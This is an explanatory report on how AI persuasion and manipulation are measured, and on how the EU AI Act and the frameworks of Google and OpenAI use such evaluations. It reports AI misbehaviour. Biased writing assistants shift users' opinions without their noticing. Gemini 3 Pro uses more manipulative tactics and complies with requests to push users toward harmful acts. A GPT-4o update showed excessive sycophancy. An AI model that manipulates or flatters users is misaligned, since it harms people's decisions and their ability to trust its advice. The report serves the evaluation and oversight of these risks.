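Participants in the advice trial knew that the chatbot had advised them, but AI writing assistants can influence people less visibly, by suggesting the next few words as they type. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favor one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterward.

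Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar changes of opinion on other public issues in two later experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants didn't notice the suggestions were biased or think the suggestions had influenced them. Warning people about the bias didn't prevent the effect.

Participants in these experiments couldn't report the assistant's influence on their opinions, but the researchers detected it by comparing the average self-reported opinions of randomly assigned groups. This comparison doesn't require anyone to know why they hold an opinion. However, participants who denied being influenced weren't necessarily wrong. If the assistant changed the opinions of a third of its users, the other two-thirds would be right to say that it hadn't changed theirs.

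People are also poor at noticing when a persuader gives them false information. In the contests between AI and human persuaders described earlier, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that these ratings had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

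Noisy measurement is unlikely to explain such a low correlation. Even if the ratings and the fact-checks each had a reliability of only 0.5, the attenuation formula would put the true correlation at 0.10. A better explanation is that participants had little opportunity to check the AI's factual claims, since it typically made about 37 of them in a conversation of around 15 minutes. The correlation covers human persuaders as well as AI, so it doesn't show that AI is especially good at hiding falsehoods. It also doesn't show that people were unaware that the conversation had changed their minds.

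In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 45 percent of respondents were quite or extremely confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, and only 5 percent were not at all confident.

Such confidence may be a poor measure of ability. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which people rated their own understanding of AI and also took a test of it. The average correlation between ratings and scores was 0.055, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.16. All three studies came from the same research program, and they tested knowledge of how AI works, which is a different skill from spotting a false claim about immigration or health.

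### Why people get it wrong

At least four causes could produce these errors, and they don't all push answers in the same direction.

| Cause | Likely error about use | Likely error about influence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Too few brief or rare uses; total time wrong in either direction | Too little change of opinion, because people forget what they used to think |
| Justification | Too much use for purposes that seem worthwhile | Too much benefit from a tool they chose; too little outside influence on their opinions |
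| Fluency (how easy something feels) | Too little time, if the work felt easy | Too much learning, speed and accuracy |
| Wish to please the researcher | Too little forbidden use | Too much advice-following, and too much change in the direction the study seems to favor |

People can change their opinion without remembering that they did. In a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, students changed their views on school busing after a discussion, then misremembered their earlier views as close to their new ones. Someone whose opinion has shifted after using a writing assistant may sincerely say that they have always held their new view.

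People who don't know why they did something still give reasons for it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. People who have adopted an AI's opinion can likewise give reasons for it that have little to do with how they came to hold it.

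Fluency could explain why the programmers felt faster. Reading and correcting an AI's code may take less effort than writing it, and people could mistake less effort for less time. Fluency could also explain why participants felt they had learned from false claims, which can be stated as clearly and confidently as true ones. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

A common objection to persuasion experiments is that participants may report changing their minds to please the researcher. This can't easily explain the results with writing assistants, since most participants didn't realize that the assistant favored a side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* argues that it also can't easily explain effects that last for months. However, most of the effect faded, and this argument doesn't rule out that some of the faded effect was politeness.

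These causes can also bias reports in opposite directions. Someone asked whether they followed a chatbot's advice may forget a small step they took, or may claim a step they didn't take to avoid disappointing the researcher. Researchers could distinguish between the causes by changing when and how they ask. If programmers misjudge AI's effect on their work because they forget, estimates made immediately after each task should be more accurate than estimates made at the end of a study, but if they misjudge it because the work feels easy, the immediate estimates should be just as wrong.

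## Do behavioral effects in paid experiments predict effects in ordinary life?

Counting signatures or donations avoids the errors people make when they describe their own behavior, but it doesn't make an experiment resemble ordinary life. In the petition experiments, paid participants talked to an AI for about seven minutes and then had the chance to sign. A real campaign would have to find people, get them to start a conversation and hold their attention. Research in other fields suggests that experiments often correctly identify what influences people but measure the size of the influence less reliably. The effect of AI on a whole population also depends on how many people have the conversation.

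### Why an observed act can still mislead

Paid participants have a reason to read what the AI writes. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran experiments with people from Prolific and also advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms. The transcripts suggest that the Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came from the advertisements. Some paid participants are also well practiced. Most of the targets of persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* took part in several conversations.

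The acts in these experiments usually take little effort, and the experiments leave out obstacles that people face in ordinary life. Those obstacles can shrink a treatment effect even if they reduce participation by the same proportion in both groups. Suppose that having to use a link emailed the next day cut the share of people who signed by three-quarters in both the treatment and control groups. An effect of 12.8 percentage points would fall to 3.2.

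Donations also have the problem that the money is a windfall. The people who gave to Save the Children were dividing a £1 bonus. Someone who gives away 20 pence of that bonus wouldn't necessarily give away £20 of every £100 they earn.

The delay between treatment and measurement also matters. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, contrast two studies of voting. In the laboratory, students voted in an abstract election about 90 seconds after the treatment. In the field, a real candidate sent voters mail, and researchers interviewed them several days later, after other messages and ordinary distractions had competed with the mail.

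Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reduced this problem for attitudes by disguising a follow-up survey. About a month after a chatbot had tried to moderate people's views on American aid to Ukraine, Walter invited them to a seemingly unrelated survey with a different researcher's name, a new design and extra questions to hide its purpose. The effect on opinions was still detectable, so a wish to please the original researcher probably doesn't explain it. It is much harder to disguise a request to sign or donate that comes straight after the conversation.

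Paid experiments may also underestimate the effect, because participants use an unfamiliar chatbot once, in a setting that may put them on guard. In ordinary life, many people consult the same assistant every day and have come to trust it.

### How well do results transfer in other fields?

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare hypothetical choices with real ones made on the same information. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) made this comparison using a 2014 survey of 1,979 citizens of those municipalities, who each judged invented applicants who varied in origin, education, language skills and other characteristics.

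In the real ballots, voters were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. A survey that showed two applicants side by side in a table found almost the same difference. Across 21 effects of applicant characteristics, the survey's estimates differed from the real ones by only 2 percentage points on average. But it underestimated how often voters rejected applicants overall, implying a rate of 21 percent when the real rate was 37 percent.

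Its accuracy also depended on who answered and how carefully. The version that looked most like the real leaflets, with one written description at a time, missed most of the penalty, so resembling a real decision doesn't guarantee that an experiment's results will transfer. In that version, 72 percent of people accepted every applicant, compared with 56 percent in the best version, which suggests that many weren't paying attention. When university students and staff completed another version, their answers showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants.

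A secret ballot is a favorable test of whether a survey predicts behavior, because voting yes or no takes little more effort than ticking a box. Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior*, note that studies comparing people's answers to vignettes with observed actions have given very mixed results. They propose that social norms and how much the action demands of people help explain when the answers match behavior.

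Coppock and Green instead tested whether treatments have similar effects in the laboratory and the field. They found 12 pairs of studies on topics such as bribery, charitable giving and political advertising, which provided 21 pairs of treatment effects. The laboratory and field effects had a rank correlation of 0.73, so treatments with larger effects in the laboratory usually had larger effects in the field.

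The article also reported an ordinary correlation of 0.80 after correcting for measurement error. According to the *Errata On Coppock and Green (2015)*, that calculation squared the reliabilities by mistake. The corrected figure is 0.65 ÷ √(0.88 × 0.90) = 0.73, which still shows strong agreement.

The comparison may still be too favorable, because researchers choose which comparisons to make and publish. In an example from Coppock and Green, the effects in eight invented pairs of experiments correlate at 0.14, but the correlation rises to 0.76 if two of the pairs go unreported. Nine of the 12 real field studies measured the outcome immediately after the treatment, so the comparison provides little evidence about acts that people have to remember to perform later.

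A larger comparison by the psychologist Gregory Mitchell points the same way. It covered 217 pairs of laboratory and field results from 82 meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.71 between the two, as the British Psychological Society reports, although the sizes of the effects often differed greatly. In 30 pairs, the laboratory and field effects went in opposite directions, and most of these pairs came from social psychology. Workplace research transferred best by a wide margin, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field*. Persuasion belongs to social psychology, the less reliable of these two fields.

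### Vaccination messages that worked only on intentions

A set of trials in California used medical records to test whether effects found in experiments carry over to ordinary life. In the fall of 2022, researchers and UCLA Health, a large health system, randomly assigned patients to receive one of 14 text messages about a COVID-19 booster or no message. The analysis covered 314,824 people. Of those who received no message, 12.4 percent got the booster within four weeks, and reminders raised that rate by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

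The researchers used different kinds of evidence to choose the wording of the messages, so they could see which kind was the best guide.

| Addition to a simple reminder | Evidence in its favor | Effect on vaccination, compared with a simple reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the booster, or praise for having had the first vaccine | Raised intentions by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in an online experiment | −0.1 to +0.3 percentage points, none statistically significant |
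| A suggestion to get a flu shot at the same time | 85 percent of 40 attendees at behavioral science conferences picked such a message as the best | −0.3 percentage points, not statistically significant |
| "Claim your dose" | Did best in an earlier field trial | +0.8 percentage points |

The experts' prediction was less impressive than it sounds, because two of their three options mentioned the flu shot, so random guesses would have picked one of those two 67 percent of the time. The result for "claim your dose" comes from an exploratory comparison between trials. But a small sample is unlikely to explain why the messages that had raised intentions failed. That comparison included more than 111,000 patients, enough to make an improvement of more than about 0.9 percentage points unlikely.

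This is a counterexample to O'Keefe's finding that intentions are a good guide to which message will change behavior. One possible reason is that the online participants read the messages more closely because they were in a study about them, while a patient could see that a text was about a booster and ignore the rest. Most of these patients had also already heard a lot about COVID-19 vaccines, so more facts may have had little effect.

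The vaccination result is compatible with correlations of about 0.7 between laboratory and field results, because those correlations come from comparing very different treatments, while the vaccination messages were variations on one short text. Similarly, the AI experiments on donations ranked very different persuaders more reliably than they ranked similar chatbots.

The vaccination trials also affect how much weight to give health studies that measure only intentions. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) describes a trial for adults aged 45 to 75 who had never had colorectal cancer screening or weren't sure whether they had. Participants either read nothing relevant, read an expert's text, read a message by GPT-4.1, or talked to a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counseling method that helps people find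 their own reasons to change. The researchers asked about their intentions to have a colonoscopy or a stool test. A colonoscopy requires an appointment, unpleasant preparation and usually a day off work, so people who intend to have one are probably less likely to follow through than people who intend to get a booster shot.

### AI conversations and real choices

Walter's experiments gave people opportunities to act, with little result. In the first, 811 Americans talked for up to six minutes with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One tried to persuade them to support keeping aid to Ukraine at its current level, and the other discussed the subject without trying to change their minds. The persuasive version moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle of a seven-point scale.

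At the end of the study, participants could copy a prewritten message and click a link to contact their member of Congress. Very few did, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Walter compares this with the 1 to 5 percent of people who typically click on commercial links. Nobody edited the messages, and Walter couldn't see whether anyone sent one.

This null result is weak evidence that the AI had no effect on political action. If 2 percent of a control group of about 400 people clicked, the experiment could reliably detect only a rise to about 6 percent or more. The chatbot's messages also didn't include a request to write to Congress, whereas the petition AIs were used to seek signatures from the start. The experiment does show that people rarely take even a small political step when nobody has spent several minutes urging them to take it.

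The second experiment compared an AI, paid human persuaders and a written list of arguments, this time about immigration. The three did not differ significantly in how far they moved opinions toward the middle. Participants then decided how much of $1 to give to someone with an opposing view, and Walter found no significant effect on that decision either. However, everyone had already received one of the three treatments, so the experiment would have missed any increase in generosity that was the same for all three.

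Kalla's eight-week field experiment, described earlier, tested AI persuasion during everyday use, but the effect it found was on self-reported attitudes, and was about a tenth as large as that of one openly persuasive conversation. A field test of behavior would combine everyday use with records of what people did.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment in healthcare, shows how researchers can test AI's influence on behavior in ordinary life. In June and early July 2025, the researchers randomly divided 179 physicians into two groups. For the 117 physicians in one group, they randomly chose which patients could use a medical AI chatbot. None of the other 62 physicians' patients had access. The trial covered 17,676 completed visits, and medical records showed what physicians prescribed and what patients did after the consultation. The researchers also tracked patients' use of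 outpatient care from October to December.

The two rounds of random assignment can reveal indirect effects. A physician who sees many patients with advice from a chatbot might start treating everyone differently. Researchers can check this by comparing patients who had no chatbot, but whose physician also saw patients who did, with the patients of the other 62 physicians. An ordinary paid experiment can't detect such effects because it treats each participant separately.

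Randomly giving people access to a chatbot also differs from requiring them to talk to it. If researchers compare everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, the average includes people who never opened the chatbot. That makes the effect smaller, but it is the relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to offer the chatbot. A campaign could do the same by randomly choosing which voters to invite to a conversation, then checking turnout records for all of them, including those who ignored the invitation.

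### Exposure and persuasiveness

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A person must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Most AI experiments guarantee that participants receive the message, and measure only whether they accept it.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, chatbots were no better than videos at the second step. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for immigrants' access to college benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.35 for a three-minute video of a teacher. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. A second experiment, on three issues, found no consistent advantage for a newer model over campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests four later models with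 a similar design, again with participants from Prolific.

Getting people to talk to the chatbot was much harder outside Prolific. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (about 0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

To see what this means for a petition, suppose that a campaign contacts one million people and 1 percent of them talk to its AI. If the effect on signing is 12.8 percentage points, as in the first petition experiment, then:

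additional signatures = people contacted × share who engage × effect = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.128 = 1,280

If all one million people had the conversation, the same effect would produce 128,000 additional signatures. The effect might also be smaller outside a paid study. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if the video ran as an advertisement on YouTube. Their median answer was 14 percent, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. The experts were judging videos and opinions, so applying their figure to the petition AI is only an illustration. The number of additional signatures would depend on how many people have the conversation, multiplied by the size of the effect outside a paid study.

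| Share of one million people who engage | Additional signatures with the full 12.8-point effect | Additional signatures with 14% of that effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,280 | about 180 |
| 10% | 12,800 | about 1,800 |
| 100% | 128,000 | about 17,900 |

With 1 percent engagement, making the AI more persuasive helps only a little. Raising the effect to 19.7 points, the figure from the second petition experiment, would bring the total to 1,970 signatures. Doubling engagement to 2 percent instead would bring it to 2,560. At 1 percent engagement, only 10,000 people would talk to the AI, so it could add no more than 10,000 signatures even if it persuaded all of them.

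*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that an average message with a huge audience will usually have more total influence than a very persuasive message with an ordinary audience. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The petition experiments fit this pattern, since the best of the eight strategies produced only about one and a half times as many additional signatures as the worst.

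The two factors can affect each other, although the argument treats them as separate. People may share a convincing message or come back to a chatbot they enjoy. People who accept an invitation to chat also differ from those who decline. If they already support the cause, the AI might be especially good at getting them to sign, as it was with supporters in the petition experiments. But some of them would have signed without the conversation, which would reduce the effect.

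### Is AI persuasion cheaper?

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. They divided the cost of reaching one person by the long-term effect, which was about 5 percentage points for both methods in their first experiment. They did not record votes, so "persuaded voter" here means someone whose answer to a question about college tuition changed.

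The comparison depends heavily on how they adjusted for real life. They assumed that the video would keep only 1 percent of its effect, the lowest estimate from any of the experts, partly because real campaigns often have very small effects. They assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. At 5 cents per view, the video costs $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter. If it kept 14 percent of its effect, as the median expert expected, it would cost $0.05 ÷ 0.007, or about $7. If the chatbot also kept only 14 percent of its effect, its lowest cost would rise from $48 to about $340.

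Chen and colleagues present the estimate as a bounding exercise and acknowledge that they may overstate the chatbot's effect. They give stronger evidence that it is hard to find an audience than that AI is cheaper.

People's opinion of AI campaigning could make exposure even harder. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 people in the United States and the UK about a possible conversation with a campaign. Respondents considered an AI less acceptable than a human campaigner and more threatening to their autonomy. They also said they would be more likely to avoid the campaign in future if it used an AI. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch don't report that respondents were less willing to take part in a conversation with an AI, which is the outcome closest to exposure. These answers concern an imagined conversation, so they may not predict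 who would reply to a real chatbot.

### Assistants that already have an audience

The case for reassurance is much weaker if the persuader doesn't have to recruit anyone. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and they expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots. A user may spend hours a week talking to an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. The companion's provider could introduce a political message into those conversations without buying an advertisement or persuading anyone to start talking.

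Chen and colleagues also expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form one-sided friendships with them, but note that a campaign would find such long-term contact expensive. A provider wouldn't face the same expense, because its users choose to spend the time and may pay for it.

However, people who pay attention to an assistant may not pay attention to what it says about politics. Someone who wants a recipe may skip over a remark about taxes. That could help explain why the effect in Kalla's field experiment was so small. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve.

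A small effect on a captive audience can still add up to more than a large effect on the few people who volunteer. If an assistant had only a tenth of the 12.8-point effect on signing found in the petition experiment, but reached all of its one million users, it would produce about 12,800 additional signatures, ten times as many as the campaign that persuaded 1 percent of people to talk. This calculation is a reason to measure this kind of influence, not a forecast, because no experiment has established that the effect on signing would shrink in the same proportion as the effect on attitudes did in Kalla's study.

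The difficulty of finding an audience therefore limits an outside campaign much more than it limits the company that runs a popular assistant, or anyone who can pay that company to carry a message or trick it into doing so. It also does little to protect individuals from harm. If a fraudster contacts a million people and 1 percent reply, there are 10,000 potential victims, and each one who sends money suffers the full loss no matter how few others respond.

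## How do AI developers and regulators use these measurements?

The company behind a popular assistant can easily reach a mass audience, and it usually also decides whether its next model is safe to release, before anyone can observe harm from that model. European law and Google's safety framework both refer to changes in people's behavior and to serious harm, but the evidence available before release consists mostly of ratings, small acts in paid experiments and counts of what the model writes.

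### Manipulation in European law

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI uses that involve subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour of a person or a group of persons". The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has the same requirements of distorted behavior and significant harm, but doesn't require a manipulative technique.

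A change of opinion therefore isn't enough for a violation. Suppose a chatbot lies to a man about immigration and his survey answer moves 10 points on a 100-point scale. The lie may be a deceptive technique, but he hasn't made a decision or suffered significant harm. If the chatbot posed as a financial adviser and talked him into sending his savings to a fraudster, the case for a violation would be much stronger.

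The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's ban on manipulative AI, published in February 2025, aren't legally binding. They separate manipulation from lawful persuasion and count psychological harm alongside physical, financial and economic harm. Self-reports can therefore be direct evidence of psychological harm under the ban, since researchers have to ask people about distress.

None of the experiments described so far covers every part of the ban on manipulative techniques. The table compares the ban with what Akbulut and colleagues measured in their manipulation experiments.

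| Part of the ban | Closest measurement |
|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Automated count of eight tactics in the AI's messages |
| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | None |
| A decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made | Differences between groups in donations, investments and other commitments |
| Significant harm | None, because participants risked only a small bonus |

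Akbulut and colleagues deliberately studied harms too small to meet the legal standard. They did this for ethical reasons, and they also argue that minor harm to each person could add up to major harm to society.

The changed decision that the ban requires is hard to prove for an individual, because a randomized experiment can't show whose decisions an AI changed. The ban also mentions groups, so average effects could still be useful evidence. Someone suing over their own losses would probably also need evidence such as chat logs and proof of what they had planned to do before the conversation.

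The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, helps companies meet the Act's separate duties for the most capable models. The four major risks it lists are harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", which can target large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. METR's (2025) draft example of a company safety framework uses the same four categories.

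Because the Code includes the words "or beliefs", attitude studies are relevant to it even if nobody acts differently. Akbulut and colleagues say that the Act and the Code both define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, but this description fits the Code only if a distorted belief counts as an outcome. The Code also lets companies choose their methods, which can include studies with people, benchmarks and simulations.

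### Google's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company's new manipulation tests included human participants.

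Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) defines a model as reaching the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts. The change must also be reasonably likely to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Evidence about attitudes alone therefore can't show that a model has reached the level.

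Google calls the manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially. The company also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level. These thresholds can be based on test results, expert judgment and other information. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google still considers it far from the critical level, the company may move the threshold.

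The framework also has a lower tier for significant but not severe harm, which covers some other risks, including chemical and biological weapons, but not manipulation. So a chatbot that persuaded thousands of users to make bad investments might do significant harm without reaching any level in the framework.

### From 610 people to a release decision

In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google used a manipulation experiment to judge risk. The study had 610 participants in the UK and was a smaller forerunner of the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. It compared flashcards with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade and could use manipulative tactics, and it recorded participants' stated views, donations and petition signing.

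Google found that Gemini 3 Pro influenced people significantly more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then reasoned, with an assumption at each step, that the results were not near the alert thresholds, that the model had not reached the critical level, and that it was acceptable to release.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| From ratings, donations and petitions to the model's persuasive ability | The instructions brought out the most persuasive behavior the model is capable of |
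| From those small acts to decisions in high-stakes contexts | People who resist or give in when little is at stake would do the same when much is |
| From the measured effect to the alert threshold | Google set the threshold low enough to give a warning in time |
| From "below the threshold" to "no severe harm" | A modest effect stays modest when the model has a mass audience |
| From "critical level not reached" to "acceptable to release" | Harm below the severe level doesn't justify delaying the model |

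The comparison with the flashcards is the best supported, because Google randomized people, or at least compared groups within the same study, and measured behavior as well as opinions. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is much weaker, because the two chatbot groups had 421 participants in total. If Google divided them evenly, the models would have to differ by about 14 percentage points for the study to reliably detect a difference in an outcome that half of people show. For a rarer outcome, such as a donation that 15 percent of people make, the difference would have to be about 10 points.

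Small improvements could therefore go unnoticed from one model to the next. If each of three new models raised the donation rate by 4 points, comparing each model with the previous one would probably miss the change, but the total increase would be 12 points. A fixed alert threshold would protect against this. Google's report doesn't give its manipulation threshold, so readers can't check how close the model came to it or whether the threshold later changes.

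The study also reports effects as odds ratios, which can't be converted into expected harm without knowing how common the act is. With an odds ratio of 2, a rate of 1 percent rises to about 2 percent, or one more person in a hundred, while a rate of 50 percent rises to about 67 percent, or 17 more. Estimating harm also requires knowing how many people the model reaches and how much damage each act does, and a study of donations and petitions doesn't measure either.

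The choice of acts measured also limits the conclusion. Donations and petitions are reasonable proxies for political influence, but less so for fraud or medical decisions. In the larger set of experiments Akbulut and colleagues published later, the AI's advantage over flip cards was greatest in finance. Developers who base a release decision on petitions could miss that a model is unusually good at getting people to give up their savings.

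These objections don't show that releasing Gemini 3 Pro was a mistake, because the critical level requires severe harm and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model could cause it. The evidence supports concluding that the model showed no sign of extreme persuasive power in a short conversation, but it gives much less support to any estimate of the harm the model would do in use.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on manipulation, up from about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report.

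### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it tests for severe risks. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

The revised framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because opinions usually shift gradually, other messages can shift them back, and researchers struggle to link any particular disaster to a change in opinion.

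OpenAI's earlier tests were also weak evidence about behavior. For its o1 model, released in 2024, the company took posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters then scored replies by people and by AI for persuasiveness on a five-point scale. These scores measure perceived message effectiveness, which O'Keefe found to be barely better than chance at picking the more persuasive of two messages. In another test, one model played a con artist and tried to get a payment from a second model, so no person made the recorded payments.

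Investigations of misuse have an advantage over such tests because they examine real campaigns with real targets. But they begin after release and focus on people who abuse the product, so they are less likely to reveal that an assistant is gradually influencing ordinary users when nobody set out to manipulate them. Removing persuasion from the framework also means that worrying results, even from a better experiment, would not automatically trigger its safeguards.

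### Tests that involve no users

Most tests of manipulation and sycophancy measure the model's behavior instead of its effect on people. In assessing Gemini 3 Pro, Google had another chatbot play a user facing a decision while Gemini advised it, then counted the manipulative tactics in Gemini's replies. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide. Google reported no evidence that this made the model more effective at changing people's minds, and relied mainly on the study with human participants to judge whether the model had reached the critical level.

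Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often, which is a process harm even when the attempts fail. Google's framework covers only outcome harm, so the increase didn't count toward the threshold.

Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. An automated classifier found few overtly harmful responses. However, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, found that Gemini 3 Pro almost always tried to persuade a simulated user to do something clearly harmful when told to. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried 35 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 less than 10 percent.

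The two results can both be correct, because a model that rarely produces extremist material unprompted may still comply when told to promote it. Neither result measures whether anyone would be persuaded. Google's human study measured how well the model persuaded people on ordinary policy topics, so it can't show how often the model would comply with a request to recruit for a violent group. A full assessment needs to measure both compliance and persuasion, since a model does little harm if it refuses to help or if nobody believes it.

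Tests of sycophancy have mostly measured the model's replies rather than their effects on people. OpenAI reported automated scores for sycophantic replies in its GPT-5 system card (August 2025), a document that describes the model's safety tests. In a sample of real conversations, it also found that sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. These figures don't measure whether those people made better decisions or repaired more friendships. For its Claude Opus 4.5 system card (November 2025), Anthropic tested for sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions by having one AI play the user and another judge the replies.

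OpenAI later added emotional reliance to its standard tests. The emotional reliance tests measure whether a model's replies encourage an unhealthy attachment. They don't track whether users become attached to the model or act on its replies.

| Test | Who receives the messages | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Google's human study | Paid participants | Stated views, donations, petitions |
| Google's count of tactics | A simulated user; some real participants | Manipulative tactics in replies |
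| Outside test of Gemini 3 Pro | Nobody; testers send prompts | Overtly harmful replies |
| FAR.AI's test | A simulated user | Attempts to persuade |
| OpenAI's Reddit test (dropped) | Human raters | Perceived message effectiveness |
| OpenAI's con artist test (dropped) | A simulated target | Payments by a model |
| GPT-5 sycophancy scores | Nobody in the automated test; real users in the sample | Sycophantic replies |
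| Claude Opus 4.5 audit | A simulated user | Sycophancy and encouragement of delusions |

Simulated users can distort even a simple count of manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues found these tactics more often in conversations with simulated users than with real participants, probably because the two behave differently. The model's replies depend on what the user writes, so a simulated user who argues longer or reveals more may provoke tactics that a real one would not. Simulated participants can also change their answers far more than people do, as the climate experiment by Doudkin and colleagues showed.

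### Why developers use proxies before release

Ethics is the main reason developers don't test for serious harm directly. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that a model's own behavior is what a company can reliably measure before release. A company can rerun an automated test on every new version within hours, but an experiment requires recruiting people, and results from a follow-up a month later may arrive after the company has released the model.

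Counts of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict influence in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which makes them less useful as a proxy for it. Google DeepMind (2026) argues that measuring both tactics and success can help it design more targeted safeguards. Training a model to avoid using guilt and threats would make its conversations more respectful, but there is little evidence so far that it would also make the model less influential.

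Critics of tests without people argue that manipulation involves two parties, so a test with only one can't measure whether the manipulation works. Akbulut and colleagues make this objection themselves. Researchers can't ethically cause a financial disaster or a mental health crisis on purpose, but the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show that they can still recruit real participants, measure what they do and use small stakes. A study could check, for example, whether people still hold a false belief after a month, or whether they verify an AI's advice before spending a bonus.

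Behavioral measures can also mislead a company if it measures the wrong behavior. In May 2025, OpenAI explained why it had released a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for excessive sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and small-scale trials suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Approving clicks and continued use are behavioral measures, but a flattering model can increase both while giving worse advice.

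Some of the missing evidence can come only after release. Google says it tries to learn from monitoring its models in use. Companies often release a new version to some users before others. If they chose the first group at random, they could compare the two groups' later decisions as well as their satisfaction. With users' consent, companies could ask both groups a few weeks later whether they had acted on the AI's advice, and check some answers against bank or medical records.
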